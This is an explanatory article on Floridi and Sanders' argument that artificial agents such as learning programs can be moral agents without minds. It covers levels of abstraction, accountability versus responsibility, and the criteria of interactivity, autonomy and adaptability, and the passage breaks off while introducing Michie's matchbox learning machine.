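# Mind-less morality: Floridi and Sanders' argument that artificial agents can be moral agents

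## How computer ethics came to ask whether programs are moral agents

Mind-less morality is the view that something can be a moral agent, a source of good or evil, without having a mind. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders, both then at Oxford, proposed it in 2004. They were thinking mainly of computer programs, but they meant the view to cover animals and organisations too. Their argument grew out of computer ethics, the branch of ethics that deals with the moral problems of computing, and a puzzle about ordinary software.

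A mail filter sorts incoming messages into wanted and unwanted, and adjusts its sorting to what its user has kept or thrown away. Suppose it deletes a job offer, and the deadline for accepting passes before the user hears of it. In a plain sense, the filter did the harm. The programmer never saw the message, and the user never asked for it to be deleted. Yet hardly anyone would call the filter guilty, so it is unclear who or what did wrong.

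### Agents and patients

Philosophers call anything that can be the source of a moral action a moral agent, and anything that can be on the receiving end a moral patient. The user who lost the job is a patient in this sense, and the dispute is over whether the filter is an agent.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, approach it by asking how the two classes relate. Write A for the class of all moral agents and P for the class of all moral patients. Logic allows five arrangements. A and P might have no member in common, which is hard to take seriously, since people plainly belong to both. P might be only a part of A, or the two might overlap with something left over on each side. In both of those cases there would have to be at least one agent that nobody could ever harm or benefit, something like Aristotle's God, which moves the world while nothing in the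 world can affect it. Moral theories have mostly kept away from such beings. That leaves two live options:

- A = P: every moral agent is a moral patient, and every patient is an agent.
- A ⊂ P: every moral agent is a moral patient, but some patients are not agents.

The standard view is that moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can be wronged, are the same beings. Kant held this view, and so have many Christian ethicists. It treats human beings as the only ones who act morally, are affected by the moral actions of others, and write moral theory. The other option is that some beings can be wronged without being moral agents. Someone who thinks that kicking a dog wrongs the dog, but doubts that a dog can do wrong, could accept this second view.

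From the 1960s onwards environmental ethics made this second picture respectable. Its advocates argued that animals, and then all living things, are moral patients, meaning that they can be wronged. Some extended this to rivers, soils and whole ecosystems. They said much less about agents. If anything that class had shrunk, because secular philosophers no longer counted gods and angels in it. Business ethicists did argue that a company can be a moral agent, but they usually meant that its acts could be traced back to the people inside it. Human beings therefore remained the only moral agents.

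Floridi's own theory, information ethics, extends the class of moral patients as widely as possible. *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope* introduces the theory by taking an ethics centred on life and replacing life with existence and suffering with entropy. Entropy here means the destruction or corruption of informational objects, not the thermodynamic quantity. At the level of description Floridi adopts, everything, including people and files, is an informational object, made up of data and the operations by which it responds to other things. Each object has a weak claim to go on existing and to flourish, which other claims can override. Agents have a duty to contribute to the growth of the infosphere, Floridi's word for the whole environment of informational objects.

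The argument about agents leaves open what good and evil consist in, so the many readers who will balk at giving a database moral standing can still follow it. The argument takes from information ethics the approach of starting with the damage and working back to the source, without assuming that the source must be a person.

### The missing culprit

Around 2000 that direction of inquiry had a practical appeal, because people who tried to trace software harm to one person often failed. A team wrote the filter, partly from components it had bought from other firms and could not fully check. Someone else wrote the specification, a manager set the release date, testers approved the program, and maintainers kept altering it after release. Automated tools produced some of the code. Once installed, the filter ran alongside other programs, and nobody had tested every combination.

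Software distribution had changed as well. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, describe how engineers used to have a contract with users and answered for the software's performance, in court if necessary. A program from the internet, by contrast, might arrive on one of a series of mouse clicks, with no point of sale or specification, and might run without the user noticing. The code of commercial software was also hidden, so even a user who noticed the program could not see what it would do.

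Some programs also learn or choose at random. That morning, the filter applied a rule that no employee of the company had written, one formed from the user's own past choices. Floridi and Sanders compare randomised programs to a coin, because someone who hands over a coin is hardly responsible for what another person decides by tossing it. They also cite Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose programmers were in their view only indirectly responsible for the win. A filter that retrains itself on every user's mail is a better example than Deep Blue, which owed most of its strength to fast search and to an evaluation of positions that its makers had carefully tuned.

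These difficulties do not all support the same conclusion. When forty people each contribute a little to a fault, responsibility is hard to divide, but it still exists. The same is true when a bridge falls down, and nobody infers from this that the bridge is a moral agent. Learning is a better reason for looking at the program itself, because the particular behaviour that did the harm may be one that nobody chose. People had already argued both sides of the practical question when Bernd Carsten Stahl surveyed the debate in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*. He reports the pragmatic case for ascribing responsibility to computers, which is that people often cannot reduce a machine's actions to human ones, and the worry that talk of moral machines gives people an excuse.

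### Software agents and artificial evil

Meanwhile, "agent" had become a technical term in computing. Programmers in the 1990s applied it to all sorts of software, and Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, tried to say what distinguished agents from other programs. They reviewed about a dozen definitions and found some far too broad. One defined an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include every program if input counts as perceiving and output as acting.

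They define an autonomous agent more strictly, as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, follows its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally alter its later input and because it runs once and then lies idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker that someone has to start fails for the same reasons, but one that watches the typing and corrects as it goes might qualify. A thermostat does qualify, as they readily admit. They also mention email-filtering agents as one class among many.

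Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent is not about morality, but two of its features matter for what came later. It makes agency depend on circumstances, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark. It also treats learning as optional. Floridi and Sanders later required learning, so an ordinary thermostat no longer qualified as an agent.

Moral agency entered the discussion with Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, who published *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* in 2000. In a 2010 interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen recalled that the work began almost by accident. A leading figure in artificial intelligence had listed topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen, a philosopher of mind and science, had been invited to write for an artificial intelligence journal,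 and he recruited Varner because Varner was an ethicist. They began by asking whether a computer could compute the verdicts of ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's.

Because ethicists disagree about what morality requires, Allen, Varner and Zinser looked for a test of moral agency that would not have to settle the matter. In 1950, Alan Turing had proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a game in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. The Moral Turing Test restricts that conversation to morality. Stahl quotes the criterion that a machine is a moral agent if the judges cannot identify it with better than chance accuracy. But a machine could give itself away by answering better than a person would. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore suggested a comparative version, in which judges say which of two sets of responses is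 more moral, and the machine passes if its responses are not judged less moral than the person's. Both versions test conduct rather than inner life, as Floridi and Sanders would also do, but they use human moral performance as the standard, which Floridi and Sanders would drop.

Allen deliberately kept the word "artificial", as in "artificial sweetener", to mark that the engineered thing differs from the natural one. Some people objected that calling machines agents helps people deny responsibility for what their technology does. Allen takes the objection seriously but thinks the phrase "artificial moral agent" is probably jarring enough to put users on their guard. He offers no evidence for this guess about psychology.

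Floridi and Sanders approached the subject through harm. Philosophers have long divided evil into moral evil, such as war and torture, for which human agents are responsible, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. In *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, they argue that this boundary shifts as technology advances, and more of what used to be misfortune becomes negligence. A future death from smallpox, for example, would count as a moral evil, because people now have the means to prevent it.

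But technology also produces cases that fit neither heading. For example, a computer-based monitor may restart during surgery because its software is not fully compatible with other programs in use, putting the patient at greater risk until it comes back on. To place such cases, Floridi and Sanders classify agents in two ways. An agent is artificial if humans constructed it, and natural otherwise. It is autonomous if it has some control over its own states and actions and pursues its goals without others directly intervening, and heteronomous otherwise. This notion of autonomy is richer than the one they adopted in 2004.

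| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous** | a person, an animal, a god | a program that works by itself on the web, a computer virus, a robot |
| **Heteronomous** | a flood, an earthquake | traffic, inflation, pollution |

Moral evil comes from natural, autonomous agents that are responsible for what they do. Natural evil comes from events such as floods, and also from natural, autonomous agents that are not responsible for what they do. Any evil that comes from artificial agents is artificial evil.

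Floridi and Sanders judge a program's action by how it changes the state of cyberspace, meaning the values of all the data in it, programs included. Human beings rank these states from better to worse, and all the value judgement in the method lies in that ranking. A program that deletes data, for example, may be a virus destroying somebody's work or a routine clearing out rubbish. An action is good if it never leads to a state worse than the one it started from, and evil if it can do so from even one starting state. By this strict standard, a filter does evil if it ever deletes a message it should have let through. Few filters in use would meet the standard, which helps to explain why the 2004 article allows a margin of error.

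An obvious objection is that artificial evil is only indirect moral evil, since people made the monitor and so did the harm. Floridi and Sanders accept this for traffic and pollution, whose behaviour depends directly on what human beings do, which reduces their new category to the upper right-hand cell of the table. For autonomous programs, they reply that a maker is related to a program much as a parent is to a child, and parents do not normally inherit the guilt for what their children do. The comparison is too weak for their argument because the maker of a program makes choices that parents do not. The maker of a filter picks the rule by which it learns, decides whether doubtful messages go into a folder or are deleted, and can distribute copies to a million households.

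### The thesis of 2004

*Artificial Evil* had established, at most, that programs can be the source of harm for which no human being is directly responsible. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines* in August 2004, extends this to a general claim about agency. Something is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at a stated level of abstraction, meaning a choice of which features to observe. It is a moral agent if it can also act in ways that cause moral good or evil. It does not need free will, mental states or responsibility. Floridi and Sanders present this approach as a complement to the older debate, which they trace to Montaigne and Descartes, over whether such agents have minds and feelings. It is meant to let ethics proceed while that debate continues. They concede that it requires admitting artificial agents to the class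 of moral agents.

The claim depends on distinguishing accountability from responsibility, words that most people use interchangeably, as Floridi and Sanders themselves more or less did in 2001. An agent is morally accountable for something if it is the source of it and the thing is morally good or evil. An agent is morally responsible if it is accountable and also has the intentional states, such as knowing and meaning what it does, that make praise or blame fitting. An agent can therefore be accountable without being responsible. This differs from everyday English, in which an accountable person is one who can be called on to explain, something a filter cannot do. In the case of the lost job offer, the filter is accountable but not responsible, so it makes sense to correct or remove it but not to scold it. The filter's accountability does not settle whether some human being is responsible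 as well.

Even opponents treat the article as a landmark. Johnson and Miller (2008) call it seminal in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, and Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) were still assessing it twenty-two years after it came out, in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*.

Opponents reject different steps of the argument. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, keep responsibility with the designer and deny that a program is a moral agent if it runs on a table of instructions that it cannot modify. Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, holds that accountability makes sense only for conscious beings. Stahl argues that computers in their current form do not grasp the meaning of the data they process, and so can reflect morality only in the most basic sense. Daniel Dennett's intentional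 stance is a rival way of ascribing agency, based on whether one can predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Another objection is that if agency depends on the chosen level of abstraction, anyone can change whether a system counts as a moral agent by choosing a different level. Some critics also think the conditions are too easy to meet, so that the mail filter and a great many other programs would count as moral agents.

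## What a level of abstraction is

Floridi and Sanders explain levels of abstraction in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* with an overheard conversation. Anne says that the thing they are discussing has an anti-theft device, is kept in a garage when not in use and has had only one owner. Ben says that its engine is not the original, its body has new paint and its leather is badly worn. Carole says that the old engine used too much fuel, spare parts are expensive and the market value is stable. A listener would guess that they mean a car, though a motorcycle or even an aeroplane would also fit.

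All three describe the same object, which Floridi and Sanders call the system, without contradicting one another. Anne describes its security, storage and past owners, as an owner would. Ben describes the condition of its engine, exterior and interior, as a mechanic would. Carole describes its running costs, maintenance costs and market value, as an insurer would. Each of these lists is a level of abstraction, and filling in the values for the items on a list produces a model of the system.

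Suppose Delia, a buyer, joins them and wants to know everything on Anne's and Ben's lists. Her level is finer than Anne's or Ben's, but it is neither finer nor coarser than Carole's, because her list and Carole's have nothing in common. The word "level" can mislead because it suggests the floors of a building, whereas levels of abstraction often can't be ranked from coarser to finer.

### From variables to levels

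Floridi gave the fullest account in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (2008), where he built the idea up from smaller parts. The smallest is a typed variable, which is a name together with its type, the set of all the values it can take. A variable called *colour*, for example, might have the type {red, amber, green}. Some descriptions that look harmless do not give a proper variable. Floridi adapts a paradox of Bertrand Russell's about a beautician who removes the hair of exactly those people who do not remove their own. If she removes her own then she does not, and if she does not then she does, so a variable for whether she removes her own hair has no well-defined value.

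An observable is a typed variable plus a statement of which feature of the system it represents. Suppose Peter and Ann both use a variable *h*, whose type is the rational numbers, for a person's height, but Peter measures in feet and Ann in metres. For somebody six feet tall, Peter's *h* is 6 and Ann's is about 1.83. They have the same typed variable but different observables. An observable is discrete if it has finitely many possible values, and analogue otherwise.

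Despite the name, an observable does not have to be something anyone can observe. It may stand for something that exists only in a conceptual model. In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* (2010), Floridi even allows observables whose values no general procedure can work out, such as whether a program will ever stop running. Computer scientists need this observable because they normally require a program to finish as well as give the right output, and checking only for wrong answers would not rule out a program that runs forever.

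The definition of a level of abstraction does not limit observables to outward behaviour, so "is conscious", with the values yes and no, would qualify if somebody could state what feature it represents. Floridi and Sanders leave mental states out of the level at which they look for moral agents. They have to defend that choice on other grounds, because the method would also allow them to include mental states.

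A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables, in no particular order. Floridi illustrates the definition with wine. A taster's level includes bouquet, acidity and sweetness, while a buyer's includes maker, vintage, supplier and price. Someone running a cellar needs to know the serving temperature and how many bottles remain. The choice of level determines which questions can be answered, so nobody can tell who supplied the wine from the taster's observables alone.

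Floridi concludes that it is a mistake to ask about a system without first fixing a level. He adapts this from Kant, who argued that some disputes, such as whether the world had a beginning in time, go wrong because both sides want an answer about the world as it is in itself. Floridi's claim goes well beyond advising people to state their variables. A lamp seems to give out light of some wavelength whether or not anyone lists wavelength as a variable, and a critic of Floridi and Sanders can hold that whether something is an agent doesn't depend on the chosen variables either.

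### Behaviour

A level lists the values that each observable can take, but some combinations of those values never occur. For example, if a crossroads has four traffic lights, each of which can be red, amber or green, the types allow 3⁴ = 81 combinations, including four greens, which no working crossroads displays. Floridi therefore adds a behaviour, a condition (or predicate) on the observables that is true of the combinations the system can show and false of the rest. For Peter's variable the behaviour might be 0 < *h* < 9, since nobody has a negative height or stands nine feet tall. A level together with a behaviour is called a moderated level.

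Predicates are especially useful for discrete systems. In much of physics, a small change in one quantity produces a small change in the others, so scientists can describe the system with differential equations and measure how far off an approximation is. But changing one character of a program can make it do something entirely different. Floridi instead describes a discrete system exactly but coarsely, then moves to finer levels until the description covers everything of interest. He compares this to what calculus does for continuous systems.

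He also admits that he does not know whether every complex system can be approximated this way, and names the mind and society as possible exceptions. This reservation is awkward because Floridi and Sanders apply the method to people and organisations as well as programs.

### One traffic light at two levels

To compare levels, Floridi defines a gradient of abstractions, which is a finite set of moderated levels with relations that connect their observables. His main example is a single traffic light.

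The coarse level, L₀, has one observable, *colour*, with the type {red, amber, green}. It leaves out how bright the traffic light is, how high it stands and how long it has been showing that colour. Colour is enough for a driver, but somebody building the light needs to know more. The finer level, L₁, has the observable *wl*, the wavelength of the light, whose type is the positive real numbers.

Most positive numbers are not wavelengths that a traffic light shows, so L₁ needs a behaviour. Floridi leaves the limits of each colour as unspecified constants. With some illustrative figures in nanometres, the behaviour p₁ is:

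p₁(*wl*): 495 ≤ *wl* ≤ 530 (green), or 585 ≤ *wl* ≤ 600 (amber), or 620 ≤ *wl* ≤ 750 (red)

A relation R connects the two levels. R(*colour*, *wl*) holds when the wavelength lies in the band for that colour, so R(red, 640) holds and R(green, 640) does not.

The relation makes it possible to translate a behaviour from one level to the other. Let p₀ be the behaviour at the coarse level. Its translation, written P_R(p₀), is true of a wavelength if that wavelength is related to at least one colour that p₀ allows:

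P_R(p₀)(*wl*) = there is a colour *c* such that R(*c*, *wl*) and p₀(*c*)

If p₀ allows all three colours, its translation is true of the wavelengths in the three bands and of no others. The two levels are consistent when

p₁ ⇒ P_R(p₀)

If the finer description allows something, the coarse description must also allow it when it is redescribed in coarse terms. The condition holds here because p₁ and the translation of p₀ allow exactly the same wavelengths.

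A finer description can rule out more than the coarse one does, but it cannot permit anything new. The engineer may, for example, restrict red to wavelengths between 625 and 635 nanometres. But if the engineer's model also let the lamp shine at 470, which is blue, the two descriptions would conflict, because no colour at the coarse level is related to 470. They would also conflict if the coarse description were of a light with only red and green, because the finer one would still allow 590.

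Floridi calls conditions like this one "quite weak" when he defines it, but later, when he defends the method against a charge of circularity, he calls it "remarkably strong". The first estimate is closer to the truth. If somebody accidentally swapped the bands for red and green, R would be wrong about every red and green light, yet p₁ would still imply the translation of p₀. Consistency shows that two descriptions fit each other under a given relation, not that either fits the traffic light. Floridi accepts this when he requires that models also fit the phenomena.

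The traffic light is an example of a nested gradient, in which each value at the finer level corresponds to exactly one value at the coarser level, and each coarse value has at least one finer counterpart. Once p₁ has excluded the wavelengths outside the bands, 640 corresponds only to red, while red corresponds to a range of wavelengths. Floridi notes that the coarse level suits a light in Rome but not one in Oxford, where red and amber shine together for part of the cycle, so the Oxford type is {red, amber, green, red-amber}. A single wavelength cannot represent two lamps at once, so the finer level would also have to change, perhaps by giving each lamp its own variable.

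In a disjoint gradient, the levels share no observables, and no relations connect them. The levels of Anne, Ben and Carole form one. Floridi gives another example, a chess game watched by someone who can see which file (column) each piece is on but not which rank (row). A rook that moves up its file seems to stay still, a bishop's move looks like a rook's move along a rank, and captures seem to happen at random. A spectator who sees only the ranks is equally confused. Floridi says the two views together are enough to reconstruct the game. That is right only if the spectators can tell one white rook from the other, since rooks on a1 and b2 otherwise give the same two views as rooks on a2 and b1. The example still shows that a system can follow strict rules yet look random at a level that leaves out the relevant observables.

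Floridi also uses nested gradients to account for emergence, where a complex system shows properties that a simpler description of it lacks. A coarse level records whether one toss of a coin came up heads or tails. A finer level records the number of tosses and the result of each, which are needed to judge whether the coin is fair. The example is good, but the formal definition fails because it counts a finer behaviour as emergent if its coarse translation violates the coarse behaviour, and the consistency condition rules out any such case within a gradient.

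### The origin in formal methods

These definitions are very formal for a conversation about a car. They come from formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematics to specify systems and prove that they work as specified. Sanders brought this approach to the collaboration, and Floridi writes that he owes Sanders most of his understanding of the technical side. Floridi and Sanders had already set out the same definitions in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004).

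Engineers who use formal methods often build a large system in stages. They first write an abstract specification of what the system must do, then write versions closer and closer to running code. At each stage they need to check that the new version still does what the previous one required. One way is a simulation, a proof that whatever the more concrete version does matches something the more abstract version permits. Floridi and Sanders require this agreement by definition, so a set of levels forms a gradient only if their behaviours already match in this way.

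Floridi recalls that he and Sanders had to develop the method, which they drew from software engineering, when they tried to define what an agent is. He applied it to knowledge, the mind and the philosophy of science afterwards. He mentions this to answer the suspicion that he picked examples to suit a ready-made method. This account does answer it, but a reader could still suspect that the two men shaped the method to suit the conclusion they wanted about agents. The definitions give little support to that second suspicion, since they closely follow techniques that computer scientists were already using for other purposes. Gobbo and Benini have since developed the mathematics further in *The Minimal Levels of Abstraction in the History of Modern Computing*. They restate the method in category theory, a general mathematics of structures and the mappings between them, and use it to analyse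 how operators, programmers and users relate to computers.

### Turing's test as a choice of level

Floridi follows Turing's imitation game in handling disputed concepts, replacing a definition with a test. He points out that societies do this all the time. For example, countries use a driving test to decide who is an acceptable driver, instead of defining one by eyesight, reaction time and coordination.

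Turing began with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. Floridi describes the game at several levels:

- The coarsest has a single observable with the type {right, wrong}, for whether the interrogator's answer was correct.
- Another records the answer itself, which is either that X is the man and Y the woman or the reverse.
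- A third records the conversation, as a sequence of triples that each contain a question, the person addressed and the reply.

In the test itself, a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. "As often" implies many rounds, so a full description needs another level of abstraction that covers repeated games.

None of these levels includes an observable for the players' appearance, their voices or what goes on inside the machine. Floridi thinks this helps to sharpen familiar objections. Someone who objects that a thinking being must also be creative or spontaneous is proposing a different level, and can be asked what the extra observable is and what values it takes. Variants of the test also become easier to compare. Using a panel of judges, a fixed list of questions or a free conversation changes what the test records, and so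 how hard it is to pass.

But Turing had to choose a pass mark as well as a level, because no set of observables determines one. The comparison with driving also has a weakness. People trust driving tests partly because they can check, from accident records for instance, whether those who pass go on to drive safely. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether a machine that passes Turing's test thinks. Floridi and Sanders treat agency the same way, fixing a level and then stating the conditions a system must meet at it, so they also face the question of whether their conditions capture agency.

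### Other things called levels

By 2008, several philosophers had attacked the idea of levels in general. Floridi agrees with them that levels are probably not layers of reality and defends them only as ways of describing it. To clarify this, he distinguishes levels of abstraction from three related ideas.

Levels of organisation are supposed to belong to the system itself. A biologist who says that cells make up organs, and organs make up animals, is describing how animals are built, not just choosing what to record about them. Levels of explanation depend on what somebody wants to understand. A teacher and a student approach the same exam question differently, and a beginner's manual explains how to do something but not why it works. Floridi treats levels of explanation as a practical kind of level of abstraction but also warns against confusing the two, which leaves the boundary between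 them unclear.

The example of a software package helps somewhat to distinguish levels of abstraction from levels of explanation and organisation. The user wants to know how to operate the package and the programmer wants to know how the machine executes it, which gives two levels of explanation. The user sees a graphic interface and the programmer sees code, which are two levels of abstraction. The software's architecture is a matter of organisation.

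The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any system that processes information: what the system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Floridi objects that Marr, like Dennett with his stances, presents certain levels as the right ones without defending the choice. The method of abstraction at least requires its users to declare which level they are using. Declaring a choice does not justify it, though Floridi denies that all levels are equally good.

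Levels of abstraction most closely resemble conceptual schemes, the systems of categories through which, according to some philosophers, a community of speakers organises its experience. Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that the idea of a conceptual scheme makes no sense if it means that speakers are confined to schemes that nobody can translate into one another. Floridi replies that this argument doesn't apply to levels of abstraction. They don't belong only to speakers, since an animal or a thermometer also interacts with the world at some level. People also aren't generally confined to one level, because they can add or replace observables, although a thermometer cannot. Levels may still be impossible to translate into one another, since no amount of information about how a wine tastes will reveal who supplied it.

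This is true, but Davidson had no reason to deny it, since anyone can discuss both the taste and the supplier of a wine in plain English. He was arguing against the much stronger idea that a whole language could express truths that speakers of another language could not. His argument doesn't defeat Floridi's levels, mainly because Floridi claims much less for them than defenders of conceptual schemes claimed for theirs.

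### Does a set of observables fix a perspective?

In 2014, the computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen raised a more technical objection, asking whether Floridi had made clear what a level of abstraction is and how to specify one. He thought a bare set of observables leaves out information about how to understand the level. He proposed adding annotations, which are notes attached to a level from outside its formal definition. They state which perspective to take towards the level and help clarify how it relates to other levels.

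Floridi's definition already includes part of this, since an observable comes with a statement of what it represents. He insists that this interpretation is necessary, because nobody could tell what a level was about if its variables were just called *x*, *y* and *z*. He also admits that the interpretation remains informal.

But each observable has its own interpretation, and van Leeuwen's point concerns the level as a whole. An insurer and a car thief might both list a car's make, age, market value and anti-theft device, with the same types and the same meanings. Floridi defines a level as a set, and sets with the same members are the same set, so the insurer and the thief are using the same level, even though one wants to price a policy and the other wants to choose a target. Floridi's names for his wine levels, such as "tasting" and "purchasing", are in effect annotations. He also writes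 that people develop models at a level for some purpose, which makes purpose part of the method but not part of the level.

Van Leeuwen applied his extended method to abstract machines, the idealised computers of theoretical computer science, and found an example with an unbounded number of levels. Floridi defines gradients as finite and had set infinite ones aside as relevant to analogue systems, so this looks like a gap he could fill by loosening the definition.

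The missing purpose matters when somebody asks whether a level is suitable, because a level can only be suitable for something. It doesn't affect what follows from a description, so the insurer and the thief will agree about what the car is worth. For example, suppose Floridi and Sanders describe the mail filter that deleted the job offer at a level that leaves out its code. Once the observables are fixed, they can settle whether the filter changes its own rules at that level. But whether that level is the right one for deciding if the filter is a moral agent depends on what the decision is for, which they would have to state separately.

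## Three tests for agency: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders decide whether something is an agent by looking at how it changes. At a given level of abstraction, a system's state at any moment is the set of values its observables have. A parked car's state might be that it is in the garage, its engine is off, its alarm is on and it has had two owners. When somebody drives it away, the first three values change and the last stays the same.

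They call a system described in this way a transition system. It consists of a non-empty set S of states and a family of transitions that take the system from one state to another. Each transition is a relation on S, a set of pairs (s, s′) such that the system can pass from s to s′. A transition is nondeterministic if a state has several possible successors, usually because the level of abstraction leaves out whatever determines which one follows.

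A transition is external if it takes input from the environment or sends output to it, and internal otherwise. Putting the car in the garage is external because it takes a driver as input. The same event can be internal at one level of abstraction and external at another. A car's acceleration to sixty miles an hour looks internal to an observer who records only its speed, but it is external if the observer also records the position of the accelerator pedal, because the driver's foot then supplies an input.

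### Why an earthquake is not an agent

In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) reworks the 2004 argument, beginning with a person called Alice. He leaves morality aside and asks what makes her an agent at all. At the coarsest level he considers, an agent is a system that is within an environment and "initiates a transformation, produces an effect, or exerts power on it".

Alice passes this test, but so does an earthquake. Floridi thinks earthquakes can hardly count as agents, so he rejects the level as too coarse. This is a change from 2001, when he and Sanders listed earthquakes among the natural agents that lack autonomy.

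At this level of abstraction, only an opinion about earthquakes excludes them from being agents. The coarse description is not false, and a historian who calls an earthquake the agent of a city's destruction has not made a mistake. The better reason to reject the level is practical. Someone studying moral action wants a class that includes people and excludes the weather, and this level cannot separate them.

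Floridi therefore offers what he calls an "effective characterization" of agents. Unlike an ordinary definition, it applies only once people have explicitly accepted a level of abstraction. He says the right level "probably" includes interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. The wording is equally cautious in the abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, which calls the three criteria "guidelines".

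### What each criterion adds

A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. Usually the system takes in and outputs values, but both sides may also act at the same time, as robots in a car factory do. The abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* gives a weaker version, which only requires a system to respond to a stimulus by changing state. A rain gauge meets this weaker requirement, although it does not affect the rain. Interactivity excludes anything that is inert or runs regardless of its surroundings.

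A system is autonomous if it can change state other than in direct response to its environment. It therefore needs at least two states and some internal transition between them. A clock is autonomous in this sense, but a vending machine that moves only when somebody puts in a coin is not. Autonomy of this kind gives a system some independence from its surroundings and its makers, but not free will. Floridi's example is Deep Blue, which he says had "learnt" from a great many games, but learning belongs under adaptability.

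A system is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. A clock is not adaptable, because it always moves its hands by the same rule. Floridi's examples of adaptable systems include programs that learn to detect fraudulent card payments or what a user likes to read, and vehicles that learn to drive on public roads. An observer can see such a system as learning how to operate from its own experience. Adaptability distinguishes the programs that interested Floridi and Sanders from ordinary software more than the other two criteria do.

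### Thirty seconds of video

To show how the criteria differ, Floridi looks for an example of every combination of them. He sets the level of abstraction at what a typical video camera records in about thirty seconds. This leaves out touch, long-term effects and anything the viewer already knows about what is on screen.

| Example | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| a rock | no | no | no |
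| ? | no | no | yes |
| a pendulum | no | yes | no |
| the solar system, or any closed system | no | yes | yes |
| a postbox or a mill | yes | no | no |
| a thermostat | yes | no | yes |
| a juggernaut | yes | yes | no |
| Alice | yes | yes | yes |

Only Alice is an agent. The juggernaut is the huge vehicle that carries a statue of the god Vishnu in procession and, in legend, crushes devotees who throw themselves under its wheels. The rock fails all three tests because the video is short and shows little detail. Over centuries the rock would erode, and finer instruments would show it absorbing sunlight by day and giving off heat at night.

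Several entries do not fit the level that Floridi has chosen. Alice belongs in the last row only if the video shows her learning something in half a minute, for example by burning her fingers on a pan and then fetching a cloth before touching it again. Otherwise the viewer is calling her adaptable because people in general are, and the level excludes that sort of prior knowledge. The solar system is also a poor fit, because the Earth travels only about 900 kilometres in thirty seconds, roughly a fourteenth of its own width. A camera far enough away to take in all the planets would show nothing moving.

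The thermostat is listed as adaptable in the table, which also conflicts with the text. A few pages later, Floridi describes a hospital thermostat that monitors the patients' condition as well as the room temperature and controls the heater. He calls it interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable. The two examples use different levels of abstraction, but this does not explain the conflict, because thirty seconds of video would reveal less about a thermostat's rules than a record of its inputs and outputs would.

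The text is more convincing than the table, which classes the thermostat as adaptable. The table would be right if somebody in the video turned the dial from 18 degrees to 22, since this interaction would change the rule for switching the heater on from below 18 to below 22. But every kitchen oven would then be adaptable too. And if the observer recorded the position of the dial, turning it would be an ordinary change of state. The thermostat is not an agent in either the text or the table, because in both it lacks autonomy.

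### Can anything adapt without interacting?

The question mark in the table stands for something adaptable that is neither interactive nor autonomous. Floridi says only that such a thing is difficult to conceive of at this level, but his definitions support the stronger conclusion that it is impossible at any level. Under those definitions, a system that is not interactive has no external transitions, and one that is not autonomous has no internal ones. A system that is neither therefore never changes state, so it has no working rule that could change.

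The solar system's row is a harder problem because the book defines a system as adaptable if its *interactions* can change its rules. Nothing could then be adaptable without interacting, so this row should be empty as well. But the abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* describes adaptability simply as the ability to change the transition rules, as does Floridi's article on the Turing test. On this shorter wording, a program could adapt in complete isolation by playing games against itself and revising its strategy. The table seems to follow the shorter wording, although the longer one is printed just before it.

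The Turing article has a further example of something that adapts before it interacts. To an observer who leaves out gravity and air resistance, Floridi writes, a swinging pendulum is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. Adding air resistance to the level makes it adaptable, and adding the whistling sound it makes in the air then makes it interactive. Neither step is convincing. Air resistance is the environment acting on the pendulum, so it ought to bear on interactivity first. It also doesn't change the pendulum's rule. In a simple model, a pendulum with drag obeys the equation

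θ″ + γθ′ + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where θ is its angle from the vertical, θ′ and θ″ are the speed and acceleration of that angle, γ is the strength of the drag, g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the pendulum's length. The swings get smaller, but the equation that makes them smaller stays the same throughout.

The longer wording suits the argument better. Floridi and Sanders want adaptability to capture learning from experience, and a system that nothing outside it can affect has no experience of the world to learn from. On that wording, adaptability requires that the environment can affect the system, so it already includes at least half of interactivity.

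Demir (2012), in *Luciano Floridi's Philosophy of Technology*, introduces a chapter in which Richard Lucas criticises all three criteria and argues that the theory built on them is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality. Demir adds that Floridi thinks the chapter rests on serious misunderstandings.

### A machine made of matchboxes

Floridi uses his most detailed example to explain the difference between changing state and changing rules. In 1961 Donald Michie, a British artificial intelligence researcher, built Menace (Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine), a machine that learned to play noughts and crosses. In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) describes it as a trial-and-error device that he first made from matchboxes and coloured beads and later simulated on a Pegasus 2 computer. He was interested in games because he saw them as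 intellectual activity in miniature.

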